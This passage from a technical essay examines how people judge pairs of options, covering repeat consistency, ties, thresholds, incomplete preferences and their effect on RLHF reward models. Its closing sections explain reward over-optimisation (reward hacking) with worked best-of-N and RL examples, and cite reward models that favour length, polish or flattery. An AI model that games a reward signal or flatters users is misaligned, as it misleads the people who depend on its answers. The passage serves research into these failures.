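Researchers who study texts have no comparable measure of distinctness, so they mostly report how often judgements match and how often people declare a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured both. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair, but only one drew on stored facts about the participant. Participants could call either answer much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same.

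Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 cases (68.0%).

| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

We would expect this pattern if larger differences are easier to judge, but with so few repeats the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, even without accounting for the answers coming from only ten people. An answer of "about the same" on the second occasion also counts as a mismatch, so some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. Some people may also have changed their minds about what they wanted from an answer.

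The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they kept only the 291 clear ones. They set aside 382 slight preferences, more than half of all the preferences people had expressed.

### How often people declare a tie

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgements, or 18%, were ties. The researchers had selected pairs in which the stored facts made a substantial difference, so ties might be more common among ordinary pairs of answers. When the models had standard instructions on using the stored facts, 10% of judgements were ties for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's.

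Tie rates vary widely across other studies. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, of which 14% were ties when people judged logic and 18% when they judged rhetoric. On Chatbot Arena, ties made up 31% of the votes. In a check of 100 items for *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators used one of two tie labels for 41% to 53% of the items.

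These shares depend on the choice of pairs and on the labels available, so none of them is a general rate of human indecision. But they suggest that forced choices hide many near-ties. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators sort 150 pairs of answers drawn from six preference data sets. By majority vote, the annotators judged 26 of the pairs to be indistinguishable paraphrases. If a data set records a winner for such a pair, the label carries almost no information about the content of the two answers.

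### Disagreement between people

Two people may answer the same question differently because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators by repeating questions to the same person, because differences between people cannot explain a mismatch between one person's answers.

Suppose each person picks answer A over answer B with some probability p, which varies from person to person, and errors are independent. Two choices by the same person then match more often, on average, than choices by two different people, and the gap between the two rates is twice the variance of p. If the rates were 68% and 60%, for example, the variance would be 0.04, so people's probabilities of choosing A would typically lie about 20 percentage points from the average.

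People therefore cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on the same questions. If everyone agreed with themselves 68% of the time, two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. So the 60% to 75% range of agreement that *TaP* (2025) gives for comparison is not enough to show that annotators want different things. In *TaP*'s own check of 300 pairs of model answers, annotators agreed with each other close to 80% of the time. They must have agreed with themselves at least about 80% of the time, so the 68% figure does not hold for every task.

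Agreement is lower on more subjective tasks, although the studies use different measures. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the three possible labels were equally common, that would mean two raters agreed 68% of the time. For *PanicToCalm* (2025), three experts compared 50 pairs of counselling replies and scored 0.415 on a similar measure, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.62.

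The lowest figure comes from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people judging the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time. Agreement did not rise with the gap in quality between the arguments, as it should have if slips were the main cause of disagreement. It was 58% for small gaps, 52% for medium gaps and 58% for large ones. However, the gaps came from a language model's judgements, which may be a poor guide to how big the difference seemed to people, although the model's choice matched the human majority's 72% of the time.

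Averaging over several people reduces both kinds of variation. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences for text and audio, found that moderate reliability took three or four raters per item and good reliability took about nine. If those terms have their usual cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.75, one rater's reliability is about 0.25. But the average estimates the group's preferences, so it doesn't make the estimate of any one person's utility function more precise.

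### What simulated humans can tell apart

Researchers often test learning algorithms on simulated humans, so they have to choose a threshold for ties. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses a simulated human to judge how a robot arm should carry things near a stove, a laptop or a person. The simulated human calls two situations equal if their values differ by at most 0.01.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose the threshold by trying three values, not by measuring people. Their learners did almost equally well with each, and the researchers kept the coarsest, 0.01, as the most realistic. The test does not show what would happen with larger thresholds, such as 0.05 or 0.1. They also applied 0.01 to total rewards, which add up several features. For a reward that can range from 0 to 3, that is only about 0.003 of the scale.

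When the simulated human does not declare a tie, it errs at random, following the logistic formula with a noise scale of 0.05. If two options are 0.02 apart, it never calls them equal, but it picks the better one only 60% of the time. On average, only 44 of every 1,000 test pairs fell within the threshold for a tie, and at least half of the test sets had no such pairs. In the studies of texts above, people declared ties in 10% to 53% of cases. The materials are very different, but a person who is right only 60% of the time would probably say "about equal" more often than this simulation does.

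*DAPPER* took its simulated thresholds from its human test, using 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on its own scale of distinctness. At 0.4, a standard method that compares behaviours from a single policy failed to learn the target within 2,000 questions, while DAPPER succeeded. At still higher thresholds, DAPPER failed too. An algorithm tested only on a very discerning simulated human may therefore seem to need far fewer questions than it would need with a real one.

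### Which answer model fits, and is the threshold constant?

A sharp threshold does not fit these measurements well. The reported-tie model allows neither the gradual fall in ties nor the wrong answers in the robot test. Differences between the five participants could explain the gradual fall, and unequal weights on height and tilt could explain some of the errors. But a sharp threshold is harder to reconcile with the people who called a text "much better" and did not prefer it when asked again three days later.

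The arbitrary-answer model is difficult to refute because it allows any behaviour in close cases. The data rule out the version in which people settle every close case by a fixed habit, since such people would always repeat their answers. The random-answer model with a tie option describes the data best. In this model, both errors and ties become rarer as the difference grows. People in the gamble experiments were also more consistent when the expected values were further apart. The model still needs a correction for time, because the match rate fell as the rounds got further apart, and it would not have fallen if errors were fully independent.

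No single threshold fits everybody, because consistency differs between people, rises with practice and depends on the material. Testing whether δ is constant along one person's utility scale requires a measured utility function, since equal gaps in money can differ in utility. Spicer and colleagues modelled the utility of a gain as the amount raised to a power, which averaged 0.54. On that curve, going from £1 to £3 adds about 40% more utility than going from £3 to £5. A person with a constant threshold in utility would therefore seem to have a varying threshold in pounds.

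None of these experiments reports δ on a utility scale. The gamble experiments measure differences in pounds, the robot test measures them in height and tilt, and the studies of texts have at most the labels "slightly" and "much". Existing methods could supply δ. Chen and Liu describe a model by Hey and Orme that adds random error with a fixed spread to each gamble's expected utility. Fitting it to a person's choices gives utilities in units of that error, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would also give the size of the error on that scale. Chen and Liu's own method could do the same, but they tested it on a simulated decision-maker.

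### From a consistency rate to a number of questions

Without a measured δ, we can still convert a consistency rate into a rough question count by assuming a typical difference in utility. The consistency rate in the gamble experiment was 80.7%. If all the questions were equally hard, people chose the gamble they usually preferred 89.2% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.892/0.108) ≈ 2.11, so the utilities of the two gambles in a pair would differ by 2.11 noise scales.

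If that distance was 0.1 on the utility scale, the noise scale s is 0.1/2.11, or about 0.047. By the standard error formula, 2s/√m, a single outcome then needs 90 answers for a standard error of 0.01, and about 345 for the estimate to fall within 0.01 of the true value nineteen times in twenty. The table shows how much these numbers depend on the assumed distance.

| Assumed difference in utility between the gambles | Noise scale s | Answers for a standard error of 0.01 | Answers to be within 0.01, 95% of the time |
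|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in every pair | 0.024 | 22 | 86 |
| 0.1 in every pair | 0.047 | 90 | 345 |
| 0.2 in every pair | 0.095 | 360 | 1,380 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 | 0.039 | 61 | 234 |

Doubling the assumed difference quadruples the number of answers, and the consistency rate does not determine which row is right. The calculation also assumes that errors are logistic and independent, and that people are as noisy with standard gambles as they were with these pairs. If they instead tossed a coin for 39% of the questions and answered the rest correctly, the earlier limit of 96 answers would apply. None of these counts covers mistakes that a person makes every time, because these do not lower the consistency rate.

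## Does "about equal" mean a difference too small to see, or no settled preference?

So far, a tie has meant that two options have precise utilities whose difference is too small for the human to see. But people may also decline to choose because they have no settled preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedoms. The person can easily see the difference between these two lives, but may not have decided how much freedom a given amount of security is worth.

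Standard utility theory rules out having no settled preference by assuming completeness. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) drops that assumption and shows that a utility function can still exist that gives the higher number to whichever option the person prefers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, because the function also ranks options between which the person has no preference. Philosophers call such options incomparable or incommensurable. Ruth Chang argues that some of them can be compared but are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

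Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model both kinds of tie. For a *hidden difference*, they use one utility function and a threshold, as in the reported-tie model. For an *unsettled preference*, they use several utility functions, and the person prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree.

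Suppose staying scores 0.9 on freedom and 0.3 on security, and emigrating scores 0.3 and 0.9. The person is torn between two weightings, one that gives freedom 0.7 and security 0.3, and one that does the reverse. Staying is worth 0.72 on the first weighting and 0.48 on the second, while emigrating is worth 0.48 and 0.72. Each option is better by 0.24 on one weighting and worse by 0.24 on the other, so the person has no preference between them.

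### The small-improvement test

We can test whether two options are exactly equal by improving one of them slightly. Suppose someone cannot choose between staying and emigrating, and we add a modest yearly grant to staying. If the two options were exactly equal, the person would now choose staying, because they prefer staying with the grant to staying without it. If they still cannot choose, the options were not exactly equal.

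The test rules out exact equality, but it cannot distinguish a difference too small to see from an unsettled preference, because a threshold can produce the same answers. Suppose the threshold δ is 0.05, staying is worth 0.46, emigrating is worth 0.50, and the grant raises staying to 0.52. The person can see the grant's value of 0.06. But emigrating is only 0.04 better than staying without the grant and 0.02 worse than staying with it, so the person calls both comparisons about equal. This is the same intransitivity as in Luce's cups of coffee.

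### Larger improvements

A fixed threshold δ limits how much an option can improve without breaking a tie. If staying and emigrating tie, staying is at most δ worse, so improving it by more than 2δ puts it more than δ ahead, and the person must notice the difference. With δ = 0.05, any improvement above 0.10 breaks the tie. The torn person in the example needs an improvement of more than 0.24, assuming it adds the same amount on both weightings.

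This test requires the learner to know δ and the size of the improvement. Two variants do without these numbers, as long as the person can see each improvement when comparing an option with its own improved version:

- Improve one option twice. Each step is worth more than δ, so together they are worth more than 2δ, and the tie must break.
- Improve each option once, and compare each improved option with the other's original. The two leads add up to the sum of the two improvements, which is more than 2δ, so at least one lead exceeds δ.

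The torn person can fail both variants. If each improvement adds 0.06, staying is still 0.12 behind on the security weighting after two improvements. If both options improve once, each is still 0.18 behind the original version of the other on one of the weightings.

These variants check the last two conditions in the definition of a semiorder, so a person who fails either check cannot have a single utility function with a constant threshold. Improving both options is the stronger check, because failing it also rules out perception that is merely coarser for some options than for others. Suppose each option has a fixed range of apparent values, and a person prefers one option only when its whole range lies above the other's. This person may fail when one option improves twice, but never when both improve once.

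Both variants assume that a person sees an improvement only if it is worth more than δ. But anyone can see that a grant of €100 is better than no grant, even if it adds only 0.001 to the utility of staying. If the person still calls the options about equal after two improvements this small, the answer doesn't show whether the difference is too small to see or the preference is unsettled. The learner should therefore check the size of the improvements with standard gambles first.

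The tests also can't rule out a threshold that depends on the pair. Someone might notice a difference of 0.05 between two similar flats but miss a difference of 0.3 between two very different countries. That person would give the same answers as someone who is torn, despite having a precise utility function.

### How wide is the band of ties?

Standard gambles are another way to check. If a person has several utility functions that all agree on the best and worst outcomes, the band of ties for an outcome runs from its lowest utility to its highest. The table compares two people who both call staying and emigrating a tie. One gives freedom and security equal weight and has a threshold of 0.05. The other can see any difference, however small, but is torn between the two weightings above.

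| Option | Freedom | Security | Band of ties with settled weights and δ = 0.05 | Band of ties with unsettled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| Emigrate | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| Move to a third country | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.60 only |

A constant threshold makes every band 0.10 wide, except near the ends of the scale, while unsettled weights make the width depend on how lopsided the option is. A person may have both limitations, which would widen each band in the last column by 0.05 on either side. But a wide band for lopsided options doesn't prove that preferences are unsettled, since such options may also be harder to judge.

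### Does the tie survive bundling?

Comparing bundles of copies can reveal a difference too small to see in a single pair, because copying multiplies it. But if the person's weights are unsettled, copying also multiplies the disagreement between the weightings. Ten copies of staying are 2.4 better than ten copies of emigrating under the freedom weighting and 2.4 worse under the security weighting, so the tie remains.

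A tie between exactly equal options would also persist. The learner can handle this by adding a small improvement to every copy of one option. An improvement of 0.01 per copy adds 0.11 to a bundle of eleven, which exceeds 2δ, so it must break a tie caused by a fixed threshold. Under the security weighting, staying would still be 0.23 behind per copy.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities, allowing both kinds of tie. They add up the evidence for each option, weighting each priority by its importance. The person is *indifferent* if the combined evidence for the two options is below a fixed threshold, and *conflicted* if the combined evidence is large enough but the difference between the options is too small a share of it.

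In some of their simulations, the person prefers one option only if the total evidence is at least 0.25 and one side leads by at least a quarter of that total. Suppose the evidence is 0.03 for one flat and 0.01 for another. The total is 0.04, so the person is indifferent. If evidence adds up across copies, seven copies raise the total to 0.28 and the lead to 0.14, and the person prefers the first flat. Suppose instead that the evidence is 0.30 for staying and 0.27 for emigrating. The lead of 0.03 is larger than the 0.02 lead between single flats, but it is about 5% of the total however many copies there are, so no bundle resolves the conflict.

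This assumes that values add up and that the threshold for noticing a difference stays fixed. If the threshold grows in proportion to the totals, as under Weber's law, a difference too small to notice stays hidden in bundles too. Some choices also make no sense in bundles. People don't emigrate eleven times, for example, and asking about eleven emigrants would elicit a judgement about other people's lives.

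### The case against a single utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that using a single utility function assumes there are no *preferential gaps*, pairs of options where neither is preferred but the two are not equally good. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They conclude that utility functions are "at best, *approximate*" representations of what people prefer.

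Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in interviews about who should receive a kidney. Each of the 20 participants talked through three comparisons, and 18 showed at least one sign, such as hedging, correcting themselves or arguing back and forth. People may also show these signs when a difference is too small to see. But such a small difference makes it hard to explain why one participant said they would not sleep well after deciding between a recipient who had a dependant and would live 10 more years and one who had no dependants and would live 20.

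A human may also report a tie because the right choice in one case depends on another. Suppose a rule will decide two cases, each time giving a benefit to either Ana or Ben, and the human wants each of them to get one. Asked about the first case alone, the human cannot choose without knowing who benefits in the second. The human has a clear preference between whole rules, but Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single cases cannot reveal a priority of this kind.

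In their example, the human also cares slightly about family. If equality has a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1, the learner detects only the concern for family and gives both benefits to the relative. This loses 0.85 in utility, while the worst possible rule loses 0.90. Detecting smaller differences in utility would not help, and neither would using a set of utility functions defined on single cases. The learner has to ask about the rule as a whole.

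### Why one function may still be good enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function is compact and can guide choices the person has never faced. A complete list of the person's comparisons, including the gaps, would take up a huge amount of space and give little guidance in new situations. They therefore look for alternatives that are also compact, such as utility functions whose values are intervals or vectors.

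Flanigan and Si's simulations measure how well one utility function performs when the learner ignores indecision and treats every answer as an ordinary noisy preference. The simulated people weigh five features and must always choose. When indecisive, they toss a coin, follow their most important decisive feature, or favour the candidate most like themselves.

| How people settle indecision | Average loss, as a share of the typical range of utility | Worst-case loss, as a share of the largest range |
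|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses support using a single function for routine decisions, but the worst cases are a reason not to use one when one bad decision matters a lot. However, both columns measure loss against a weighted sum of the person's priorities, and Flanigan and Si explicitly do not claim that the person most prefers the rule with the highest sum. If the person has no settled way to trade the priorities off, the simulations leave out the harm of deciding the trade-off for them.

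Letting people report indecision also speeds up learning. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports reduced the summed error in the weights to below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. A learner that received forced choices, from people whose errors followed exactly the pattern it assumed, still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions. Discarding the indecisive answers left an error of 0.34. As with reported ties for a single outcome, the answer "I can't decide" places the weights close to a known boundary.

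Offering separate answers for indifference and conflict made almost no further difference to the speed of learning. A single "can't decide" button is therefore enough if the only goal is to learn the weights, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict.

### What forced answers hide

A person who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently each time. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that such people may combine their utility functions using a weight they never make explicit. If the torn person draws a new weight for every question, with all mixtures of the two weightings equally likely, they will choose to stay half the time. An improvement of 0.06 raises that share to 62.5%. A learner that assumes logistic noise with s = 0.05 would estimate the improvement at only 0.026.

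Such reversals look like mistakes, which affects whether a machine should leave decisions to the person. Benavoli and colleagues study a robot assistant that can act, do nothing, or let the human decide. Letting the human decide is always at least as good as the alternatives if the human never errs, but it is never the best choice if the human sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty about the human's utilities. Forcing people to choose between incomparable options makes them seem error-prone and weakens the robot's reason to consult them.

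When answers come from many people, an even split can also mean that they disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask which explanations a learner can tell apart using different kinds of question. The table shows three populations that split evenly when forced to choose between A and B, assuming that anyone without a preference tosses a fair coin.

| Population | Forced choices for A | Same person's two forced choices match | Abstentions, if allowed |
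|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers at random between preferring A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these populations, however many the learner collects. To separate all three, the learner needs to repeat questions to the same people, which reveals the lasting disagreement in the second row, and let people abstain, which reveals the lack of preference in the third.

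Uneven votes are ambiguous as well. If 70% choose A and people with no preference toss a coin, those people could be anywhere from 0 to 60% of voters. At 60%, half of them would choose A, along with the 40% who prefer it. If undecided people lean one way by an unknown amount, the vote may not even show which option more people prefer. Suppose 40% have no preference and all pick A out of habit, while 20% prefer A and 40% prefer B. A wins by 60% to 40%, although twice as many people prefer B.

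Using abstentions also takes fewer answers than using repeats. Suppose the learner wants to classify one comparison with 95% confidence, and both the share of abstentions and the measure of lasting disagreement are at least 0.13 from their cut-offs. The formulas that Saravanan and colleagues prove then require about 570 answers with an option to abstain, 9,100 pairs of repeated answers and 36,000 ordinary forced choices. These bounds are cautious. Simulations that combined 512 forced choices per comparison with at most 64 of each of the other two kinds identified the populations reliably. But the simulated people abstained exactly when they had no strict preference.

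An abstention does not show whether the person saw no difference or had no settled preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a single abstain button reveals only the combined share of the two cases, whereas separate buttons for "tie" and "cannot compare" reveal each share. The proof assumes that people know which state they are in and press the right button. But a person who cannot see a small difference may well say that the options cannot be compared, so the improvement tests are still useful for checking the labels.

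### What the learner should store

If "about equal" means a difference too small to see, the learner needs at most an interval for each option's utility. If the person is forced to choose and answers arbitrarily when the difference is below the threshold δ, the interval extends δ either side of the estimate. If the person reports ties without error, or makes independent random errors, the learner can narrow the interval until a single number is enough. When the learner has to pick between two options that tie because their difference is below the threshold, either choice loses at most δ in utility.

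When a preference is unsettled, giving each option an interval of utilities discards too much information. Suppose both of the scores for staying rise by 0.02, so that its utility interval moves from 0.48–0.72 to 0.50–0.74. The new version is better under both weightings, but we can't tell that from the intervals because they overlap. A set of utility functions keeps this information because each function records the utilities of both versions under the same weighting. If utility is a weighted sum of two features, the set can be described very compactly. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the weight on freedom describes the torn person's preferences completely.

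Benavoli and colleagues show that a learner can recover such a set from choices. In a simulated example, their method learned two utility functions from 100 choices in which the person could keep more than one option. It learned only how each function ranks the options, so measuring the gap between staying and emigrating would still require lotteries or some other information about the size of the differences.

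The learner can also use the set to tell when to hand a decision back to the person. Staying is 0.24 worse than emigrating on one weighting and 0.24 better on another, which a single score of 0.6 for both would hide. If the learner must decide without the person, Aumann's result supports using one number, because maximising his utility function never selects an option when the person prefers another available one. The learner should not treat that number as evidence that the person would have made the same choice. If it does not yet know why people reported a tie, it should store the tie, because it cannot recover "about equal" or "cannot compare" from a recorded winner.

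## What does coarse feedback do to a reward model that is then optimised?

A learner that stores intervals or sets of utility functions can still tell a near-tie from a clear preference. The usual way of training language models on human preferences instead gives each output a single score, then trains the model to produce outputs that score highly. Small errors in the scores can do much more harm in the second step, because training favours outputs whose scores are too high.

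### From comparisons to a trained model

The procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model r, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. If the annotator chose y⁺ and rejected y⁻, the fitting minimises the average of

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

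This penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The formula is again the logistic (Bradley–Terry) model, so the scores measure utility in units of the noise scale, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to

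(starting probability) · exp(r/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this relation to skip the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the comparisons directly, and the score of an answer is β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its starting probability.

Many annotators contribute to one set of scores, whereas the idealised problem has one human and a careful questioner. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, points to theorems showing that no way of combining people's preferences satisfies every fairness criterion at once. He adds that annotators' preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, although the reward model is fitted as if their answers were independent.

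The learner also doesn't usually choose pairs for how informative they would be. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a common method in which N answers are sampled from a language model and the best is paired with either the worst or a random one of the rest. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

The reward model has to score answers that nobody compared. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10^94 strings of twenty words, and no data set covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

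### A guarantee that needs accuracy everywhere

Suppose the learned utility û(y) is within ε of the true utility u(y) for every possible answer y. Let a be the answer with the highest learned utility and b the truly best one. Then

u(a) ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because a has the highest learned utility. The learner's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best answer. No smaller bound is possible, because if two answers are worth 0.50 and 0.60 and ε = 0.05, both may have a learned utility of 0.55, and the learner may pick the worse one.

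The same holds for expected utilities. A language model produces different answers with different probabilities, and if every learned utility is off by at most ε, so is any weighted average of them. The available language model with the highest average learned utility therefore has a true average utility at most 2ε below the best.

If the human must choose an option in every standard gamble, the answers can only guarantee utilities accurate to within about δ, so the loss could be as large as 2δ, or 0.10 when δ = 0.05. If the reward model's scores are measured in units of the noise scale s, an error in the scores is multiplied by s to get the error in utility. When s = 0.05, scores accurate to within half a unit everywhere give a utility error of at most 0.025, which limits the loss to 0.05.

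### What optimisation does to rare errors

Developers cannot check every possible answer, so they test a reward model on a sample. A good result shows that the average error is small for answers like those in the sample. How useful this is depends on how strongly the scores then influence which answers people see.

The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-N selection*, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer is at most N times as likely to be selected as it is to appear in a single draw. So if the average error over single draws is ε̄, the average error over selected answers is at most N · ε̄. By the argument above, selecting by learned scores loses at most 2N · ε̄ compared with selecting by true utilities, a guarantee that weakens as N grows.

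Suppose the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers exactly right, and the utilities of those answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining answer is worthless and of a kind no annotator has seen, but the reward model gives it the maximum score of 1. The average error is only 0.001.

| Answers drawn, N | Chance that the worthless kind wins | Average score of the winner | Average true utility of the winner |
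|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

True utility rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" score as they optimised a smaller reward model trained on its labels. The true score rose and then fell. Pukdee and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that too large an N can make the selected outputs worse.

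Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if the penalty β is small. Suppose the worthless kind again makes up one answer in 1,000 and scores 1, while all other answers score 0.5. According to the formula for the optimum, the worthless kind makes up 0.3% of answers after training with β = 0.5, 13% with β = 0.1 and 96% with β = 0.05. A large β prevents the collapse but also limits how much the language model can improve.

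A natural remedy is to collect new comparisons of the answers that the optimised model produces. Annotators would soon identify the worthless ones. But once the obvious failures are gone, the remaining answers may all be fairly good, so annotators would have to judge pairs that are closer in quality.

### What close pairs cost

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), two quantities largely determine how many comparisons a reward model needs. One is the *margin*, the difference between the true scores of two answers. If the error in the learned difference is smaller than the margin, the learned scores rank the answers correctly. Scores are measured in units of the annotator's noise scale, s, so every margin is smaller for a less discerning annotator, whose s is larger. A utility difference of 0.05 is a margin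 of 1 when s = 0.05, but only 0.5 when s = 0.1.

The other quantity is *connectivity*, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter later. For any two candidate reward functions, we can divide their average squared disagreement about the compared pairs by the variance of their disagreement over the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can have. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, adding the same amount to the scores of C and D leaves the score difference within each pair unchanged. Connectivity is then zero, and repeating these comparisons will never show whether A is better than C. With ten answers, connectivity is about 0.11 if annotators compare only neighbours in a chain, and 2.2 if they compare all 45 pairs equally often.

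The share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly is at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C/(k² · λ),

where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C is a term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The bound holds for every k. It gives up on pairs with margins below k. Among the rest, an error can reverse a pair only if its square exceeds k², and this is rare when the average squared error is small.

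In this bound, C typically falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so the same guarantee for margins half as large takes sixteen times as many comparisons. The number actually needed may be lower, since detecting a difference half as large by repeating one question takes only four times as many answers.

A simulation with 16 items multiplied all the true scores by the same factor, which has the same effect as changing the annotator's noise scale. Choosing pairs for higher connectivity improved accuracy when the scores were far apart, but not when they were close together.

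The researchers also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
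| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback did best, and those trained on the two data sets with the lowest connectivity did worst. This fits the theory, but four data sets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people. Still, the gap of about eight percentage points between the best and worst models shows that accuracy on one kind of comparison need not carry over to another.

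Best-of-N data can widen the margins. Suppose the annotator always finds the best of N answers, and the rejected answer is a fresh random draw. If there are many possible answers, the learned difference between two of them is close to

(N − 1) · ln(F/F′),

where F and F′ are the shares of the language model's answers that are no better than each of the two. For answers at the 90th and 45th percentiles, the difference is 0.69 with N = 2 and 10.4 with N = 16. But a large N also reduces connectivity, because almost every comparison then involves one of the very best answers.

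Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when human labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. However, finding the best of 16 answers takes more work than choosing between two. The researchers suggest a knock-out tournament, which they count as log2(16) = 4 comparisons. By that count, the 2,048 pairs would take 8,192 comparisons, the same number as with N = 2. A knock-out actually takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, or 30,720 in total. If the human's comparisons are coarse, the winner may also be 4δ below the best answer. Large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many answers almost at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long texts.

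### Allowing, dropping or forcing ties

Annotators are also most inclined to say "about equal" when pairs are close. Developers can record these ties, drop them, or require a choice. Suppose an annotator perceives the difference between two responses with logistic noise and reports a tie when the perceived difference is at most one noise scale. If forced to choose, the annotator picks whichever response seems better. The table shows the difference a standard reward model would learn from many such judgements.

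| True difference, in noise scales | Share of ties | Learned from forced choices | Learned if ties are dropped | Learned if a tie counts as half a win each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.00 | 3.89 | 2.61 |

Dropping ties exaggerates every difference in reward between answers, because it removes the judgements that best show how close two answers are. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the differences. Both methods preserve the order of the answers but can distort trade-offs, because they change small and large differences by different proportions.

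Dropping ties can also reduce connectivity. If an annotator with a sharp threshold rates every pair of neighbouring answers in a chain as about equal, no comparisons remain, and the reward model learns nothing about the chain.

Forced choices do best in the table only because this annotator has no habitual way of settling near-ties. Suppose 30% of pairs are near-ties and annotators always settle them by picking the longer answer. In the other 70%, the longer answer is better half the time. The longer answer then wins 65% of all comparisons, which corresponds to 0.62 noise scales. If paired answers typically differ by 100 words, a reward model based only on length would learn a bonus of 0.62 noise scales per 100 words. An answer that is 1,000 words longer but no better would score 6.2 noise scales higher, or 0.31 in utility with s = 0.05.

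None of the annotators' choices lost more than δ in utility. The large error comes from applying a habit far beyond the pairs where it did no harm. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* cites studies in which preference-based metrics gave higher scores to longer replies, polished style or flattery, sometimes despite factual errors. Annotators' habits in close cases are one possible cause, but people may also like these features for their own sake.

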